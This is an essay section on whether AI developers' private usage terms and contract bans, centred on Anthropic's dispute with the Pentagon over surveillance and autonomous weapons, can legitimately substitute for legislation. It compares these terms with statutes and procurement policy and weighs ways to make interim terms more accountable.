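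Enforceability matters more here than for documentation, because the safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about. A written ban that nobody enforces would do little to achieve this, so a provider could hardly rely on one alone. If a court struck down the provider's terms, the provider would still have to prevent the images by other means, such as filters. Under the amendments, what a developer must do about people who get around the safeguards depends partly on how it distributes its model, including whether it releases the model as open source.

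### What a statute would change for the Pentagon

The EU's AI Act can't replace the two bans that Anthropic wanted to keep in its Pentagon contract, because it is European law and excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. As Senator Warren noted, no US law bans the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, its policy on these weapons. Congress can then object, but the requirement doesn't limit what the Pentagon may change.

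A statute containing Anthropic's two bans would bind the department whichever company's model it used, so the department could no longer get around one vendor's refusal by buying from another. The statute would also affect existing contracts without renegotiation. The all-lawful-uses clauses that OpenAI and Google accepted permit only lawful uses, so they would no longer cover a use that the statute made illegal.

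A statute would also be harder for the department to set aside than its own policy. The board Hegseth created in January might be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09, but it couldn't waive an act of Congress.

The statutory ban would work even if every vendor's terms were unenforceable, provided somebody could detect violations. Inspectors general and congressional committees can ask for records that a vendor would never receive. But they would have to know what to ask for, and much of the work would be classified. Someone whose phone records the department had searched might never find out, and so never sue.

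A law's wording would matter as much as a contract's. In the earlier example, an office buys a million Americans' location records and asks a model who regularly attends protests. A law against buying such records would stop that project, but it would still allow the department to run the same search on records it had obtained another way. A law against "mass surveillance" might cover both searches, but Congress would have to define the term.

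## Whether private terms can legitimately stand in for legislation

No US statute specifically bans either of the two uses Anthropic refused to permit, so for a time the clearest bans were a few sentences in a private company's policy. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the policy is supposed to achieve. Defenders of private terms make three claims and often conflate them. The most modest is that a company may refuse to supply its model for a use it objects to. A bolder claim is that its terms may serve as a stopgap until a legislature acts. The boldest is that private terms may substitute for legislation indefinitely.

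A company's terms are easiest to justify as a refusal, because a refusal concerns what the company itself will take part in. To defend them as a stopgap, one has to show that the company's rule is better than no rule, and to defend them as a permanent substitute for legislation, that it is better than a rule voters could change, which is much harder. Someone can therefore believe both that Anthropic was entitled to refuse the Pentagon and that it should not set the country's surveillance policy.

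### The right to refuse

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) starts from two principles: companies may choose their customers and set their terms, but in a democracy the military must control how it uses its tools. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions. Rozenshtein thinks the two principles are mostly compatible, because a company can refuse to sell and the government can buy from another company.

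The government's supporters accept much of this. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, agrees that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business", but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Leigh Ann O'Neill (2026), AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, similarly argued in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control cannot rest with a "private permission structure".

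The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the California case, together with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups. Moral theologians also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to *Amici Chide Trump Admin For Calling Anthropic A Security Risk* (Lotshaw, 2026). A supplier has a better reason to refuse on grounds of conscience when it stays involved after the sale, as an AI developer does by training each new version of the model.

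The F-35 comparison also leaves out reliability. An aircraft manufacturer tells the buyer at what speeds the aircraft becomes unsafe, and Anthropic presented its ban on autonomous weapons as a limit of that kind. But the manufacturer's limit is only a warning, which a pilot can still decide to exceed in an emergency. AFPI objects that a contractual ban takes that decision away.

The best reply to the objection that private terms give companies a veto is that the government knew the terms when it bought the product. The administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026). Anthropic also had no technical means of blocking a request, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

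This reply is weaker if the customer can't realistically leave. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Claude, and that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. A refusal at that point would work much like a veto, whatever the company intended. A vendor has a better claim to refuse if it states its limits before the sale and allows time for a handover.

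Rozenshtein offers a useful test for people who side with Anthropic mainly because they dislike the current administration. If a president elected in 2028 relied on xAI, and xAI refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, that president should be able to switch suppliers, just as the current one can. The refusal would then be a nuisance, and would become a serious problem only if xAI's terms decided how the country handled asylum claims.

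### The case for a stopgap

The best argument for using private terms as a stopgap is that Congress wrote the relevant law before anyone could do what AI now makes easy. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) set out the details in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). The main statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain records from communications and computing providers, but it doesn't cover data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information.

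Agencies can buy data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in January 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search that data. The military also bought data from a company whose sources included a Muslim prayer app and a dating app.

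The government could once make only limited use of the data it bought, because people had to read it. AI removes that limit, and the ACLU and CDT add that it can attach names to anonymous phone location records. When the government calls such a search lawful, that may mean only that Congress never considered the practice.

The government could answer that Congress has had time to consider its data purchases, which have been public knowledge since at least 2021, and could have banned them. That is a fair point about buying data, but a weaker one about analyzing the data with language models, which were far less capable in 2021.

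Developers also argue that they know how their models fail. The government's lawyers gave this argument some support. At a hearing in July, they said AI models were so "enormous and opaque" that the department couldn't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The government cited this as a reason to worry about depending on Anthropic, but it is also a reason to take the company's warnings seriously.

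A developer's knowledge of its model gives it better grounds for banning autonomous weapons than for banning surveillance. The developer may have the best evidence on the technical question of whether the model can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, but AI engineers have no special authority on the political question of how closely a government should watch its citizens. Rozenshtein notes that AI analysis of public information might be what intelligence agencies need to find real threats, and that autonomous weapons might sometimes save lives.

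Private terms also have the advantage of speed, since a company can change its policy in weeks, while Congress may take years. OpenAI announced new surveillance language for its Pentagon contract three days after reaching the deal. But companies can remove protections just as quickly, as OpenAI did when it dropped its explicit ban on military use in 2024.

Private terms used as a stopgap also restrict only what the company chooses to restrict. The ACLU and CDT, which supported Anthropic, cite reporting that the company had not objected to the use of Claude on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information can include Americans' messages to foreigners, which the government collects without a warrant. The ACLU and CDT acknowledge that this raises "important questions" about where Anthropic drew its line.

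### Who gave developers the authority?

Klyman objects that nobody elected technology companies to decide which uses of AI are acceptable. Developers write their policies without outside input, and Klyman thinks the policies largely reflect the developers' own legal, political and reputational risks. For example, in the 2024 survey, more policies explicitly banned disinformation than child sexual abuse material.

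The people most harmed by a bad rule may have the least influence over it. Klyman gives the example of groups that try to make drug use safer, whose advice could fall under a ban on content about illegal drugs. A large hospital might be able to negotiate an exception, but a small needle exchange probably couldn't.

Developers have tried to consult the public. Anthropic, for example, surveyed Americans about how language models should behave and used their answers to train a model. Klyman considers such efforts inadequate. The company still decides whom to ask and which answers to follow. Customers also have some influence because they can go to a competitor, but that doesn't help people who aren't customers, such as someone whose stalker uses the model.

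This dispute is older than generative AI. In *Boilerplate*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (2013) argued that standard contract terms threaten the rule of law when they remove customers' legal remedies, such as the right to sue in court, because a company can then delete rights that a legislature or court created for everyone, and do so for millions of people who never read the terms. Omri Ben-Shahar (2014) replied in a review, *Regulation Through Boilerplate*, that consumers care what the terms do for them, not who wrote them. He also doubted that people understand the law's default rules any better than they understand fine print.

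Radin's argument applies directly to some AI terms, such as arbitration clauses and caps on damages. It applies less well to a ban on stalking, which takes away no right that a legislature meant to protect. A ban on political campaigning falls in between, because it limits conduct that lawmakers deliberately left free. Radin proposed judging a term by the kind of right it affects, the quality of the customer's consent and how widely companies use it. By that test, a campaigning ban is harmless at one small startup but would be worrying at every major developer.

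Ben-Shahar's reply also has a gap when applied to AI, because cheaper products may compensate customers for harsh terms but do nothing for people outside the contract. A chapter on standard terms, excerpted by Public Citizen, calls such terms "mass private regulation" when a whole industry uses them. It argues that they have cumulative effects on the public, which courts easily miss when they look at one contract at a time.

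### Uneven rules, willing rivals and cautious researchers

If one company refuses a use, a rival may allow it. Rozenshtein concludes that Anthropic's position "can't actually constrain the government", which can get an unrestricted model elsewhere. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

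The best reply is that one company's refusal can change what others agree to. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's contract amendment to this backlash rather than to any formal review. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have indirectly led to a limit on surveillance that Anthropic could not get the department to accept. But this influence depended on public attention, which might not last until the next contract.

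To address uneven rules, Klyman proposes that developers agree on which uses are unacceptable and make their policies compatible. That would help customers who use several models and cloud companies that enforce several policies. It would also make developers' lack of a mandate more serious, because customers who disagreed with the consensus could not switch to a developer with different rules.

Use restrictions can also discourage people from studying the models. Henderson and Lemley report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, accusing them of breaking the terms of service. Klyman cites a study that found none of seven major developers had a comprehensive exemption for researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such research. Companies can reasonably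 reply that a researcher testing a model for weaknesses may look just like an attacker. That is a good reason to ask researchers to register, but it doesn't justify punishing them for what they find.

### Whether private terms should ever be permanent

Very few people in this debate defend private terms as a permanent substitute for law. Amodei himself argued that the law had not caught up with AI, which implies that it should. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* opposed blacklisting the company but said that Congress should define and enforce the disputed limits. Daniel Castro of the technology think tank ITIF agreed that neither executive pressure nor private contracts should settle those limits, according to the think tank's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026). So did senators from both parties.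 The Republican Thom Tillis said that "Congress needs to weigh in", and the Democrat Gary Peters objected to the tight deadline, as Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reported.

These statements date from February and March 2026, and no statute containing Anthropic's two bans was known as of December 5. If Congress never acts, private terms meant as a stopgap will end up replacing legislation without anyone having argued that they should.

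Henderson and Lemley identify one reason to keep some private terms permanently. The First Amendment prevents American legislatures from banning much hate speech and disinformation, so future statutes are unlikely to cover it, but a company can refuse to let its model produce it.

Henderson and Lemley also warn that AI systems may become the main way people find information, and that a few companies may control them. Users can choose among dozens of developers with different rules on offensive speech, but three developers that share one rule can suppress lawful speech almost as effectively as a government could, without the constitutional limits. This risk helps explain why Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to "private fiat" where legislatures can act. They accept that regulation can also be unreasonable, but note that it is at least subject to a political process and public oversight.

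### Comparing private terms with real laws

The table below compares three private instruments with statutes and executive procurement policy (the rules officials set for government purchases) on six criteria, because comparing private terms with an ideal legislature would be unfair. Consent refers to whether the people a rule affects have a say in it, accountability to who can replace or overrule its authors, and remedy to what anyone can do after a breach.

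| | License | Usage policy | Government contract | Statute | Executive procurement policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users take it or leave it, and later recipients may never see it | Customers take it or leave it | The parties bargain, but the public has no say | Indirect, through elected legislators | Indirect, through an elected president |
| Publicity | Usually public | Public, except for special terms | Often secret or redacted | Text is public, but official interpretations may be secret | Main documents are often public, but waivers may not be |
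| Accountability | Market pressure | Market and public pressure | Congress can question officials, if it knows the terms | Elections and courts | Elections, Congress and courts |
| Durability | High if the list of bans is fixed | Low | Moderate, since the government can usually end it | High, even when the law is out of date | Low |
| Coverage | One model and its derivatives | One company's customers | One vendor and one customer | Everyone the law names | Every vendor to the agencies covered |
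| Remedy | A lawsuit that may fail | Closing the account | Ending the contract or a later claim | Penalties and court orders, if someone can prove a violation | Mostly decisions about contracts |

Statutes clearly cover more than private terms do, but their advantage in publicity is smaller than it seems. The ACLU and CDT describe how the government used a law about records "relevant" to foreign intelligence investigations to collect information on virtually every American phone call for nearly a decade. The public could read the law but did not know how the government interpreted it until Edward Snowden revealed the interpretation.

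Lawsuits over secret surveillance are also an unreliable remedy, because the government argues that plaintiffs can't show they were watched, or that the case would expose state secrets. The ACLU and CDT conclude that "all lawful uses" is an inadequate limit because officials often decide in private what is lawful. The same officials could read a contract's ban on "mass surveillance" narrowly too, and fewer people could challenge that interpretation.

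A statute stays in force when the president or the supplier changes, which is Rozenshtein's main reason for wanting one. But statutes can also stay in force for too long, and the age of the 1986 act is a large part of the problem.

Executive procurement policy is more democratic than a vendor's policy because voters choose the president, but it can be less stable, as the administration's reversal on Anthropic's restrictions showed. Accountability also requires people to check how officials use their power. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that officials are gaining power to waive rules while retirements, buyouts and layoffs shrink the purchasing workforce that should oversee those waivers.

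The public learned about the terms of OpenAI's Pentagon deal from excerpts that the company chose to publish. The General Services Administration (GSA) used a better process for its AI clause, in which companies, civil-liberties groups and outside lawyers could read the drafts and object.

Government contracts do worst on remedies. Even the usual process, in which a vendor keeps working and claims money later, may not be available. Tillipman notes that many AI deals may be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main purchasing rules and the usual law on contract disputes. Anthropic's $200 million contract was one. The parties to such an agreement have only the dispute process they negotiated, and they may not have negotiated one.

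The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* argues that OpenAI's only way to force the government to comply is its freedom to walk away. Walking away would come too late for people whose records the government has already searched. A usage policy works better against an ordinary customer, whose account the provider can close the same day. The argument for private terms as a stopgap is therefore more convincing for fraud or stalking by private customers than for secret government surveillance, where the need for a rule may be greater.

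### Making interim terms more legitimate

An end date can keep a stopgap from becoming permanent. A contract could ban searches of bought location data for two years, after which the parties would have to renew the ban or explain publicly why they had dropped it. Some surveillance laws already need periodic renewal, including Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Jeramie Scott (2026) urges Congress to use the renewal of Section 702 to close the loopholes for bought data and incidental collection.

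A private deadline would put much less pressure on Congress. If the ban lapsed automatically, people would lose protection because legislators had done nothing, so a required review is safer. For autonomous weapons, it would make more sense to end the ban once a model met an agreed standard of reliability than on a set date, since unreliability was Anthropic's main reason for the ban.

Public bodies could also write standard clauses. Henderson and Lemley note that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration has raised the possibility of an agency reviewing and approving model licenses before developers release the weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes standard usage-policy templates and licenses designed for open-weight models. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through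 Defense Procurement* argues that when governments buy military AI, they can turn legal and policy aims into contract requirements that influence a system's design.

A clause has a better claim to authority if a public body writes it, but that doesn't make it a good clause. "Any lawful use" is standard language that a public official ordered. Klyman describes Chinese guidance from 2024 that lists 31 risks AI developers must prohibit, including subverting state power. The GSA's practice of publishing drafts and taking comments would be a useful safeguard, although an American agency that required bans on lawful speech would still be limited by the First Amendment.

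The vendor also often can't see a breach, a weakness that independent audits would address. In a separate paper, Tillipman (2026) argues that the government's failure to secure transparency, audit rights and safeguards matters more than the question that has dominated the public debate. An inspector general or an outside auditor with a security clearance could examine a sample of searches and report violations to Congress. The vendor would know that someone was checking compliance with its terms but would gain no say over operations, which should satisfy much of AFPI's objection. The auditor would still find violations only after they happened, and would need staff and a workable definition of surveillance.

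Publishing the contracts would be the simplest of these changes. Tillipman notes that outsiders can't judge whether the companies' red lines are enforceable without knowing the full text and the type of agreement. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a description of a model's technical safeguards could help someone evade them. But an adversary would learn very little from a term that forbids the department to monitor Americans with purchased data. If the department published such terms from all its AI contracts, legislators could see which limits it already accepts and decide whether to require them for every vendor.
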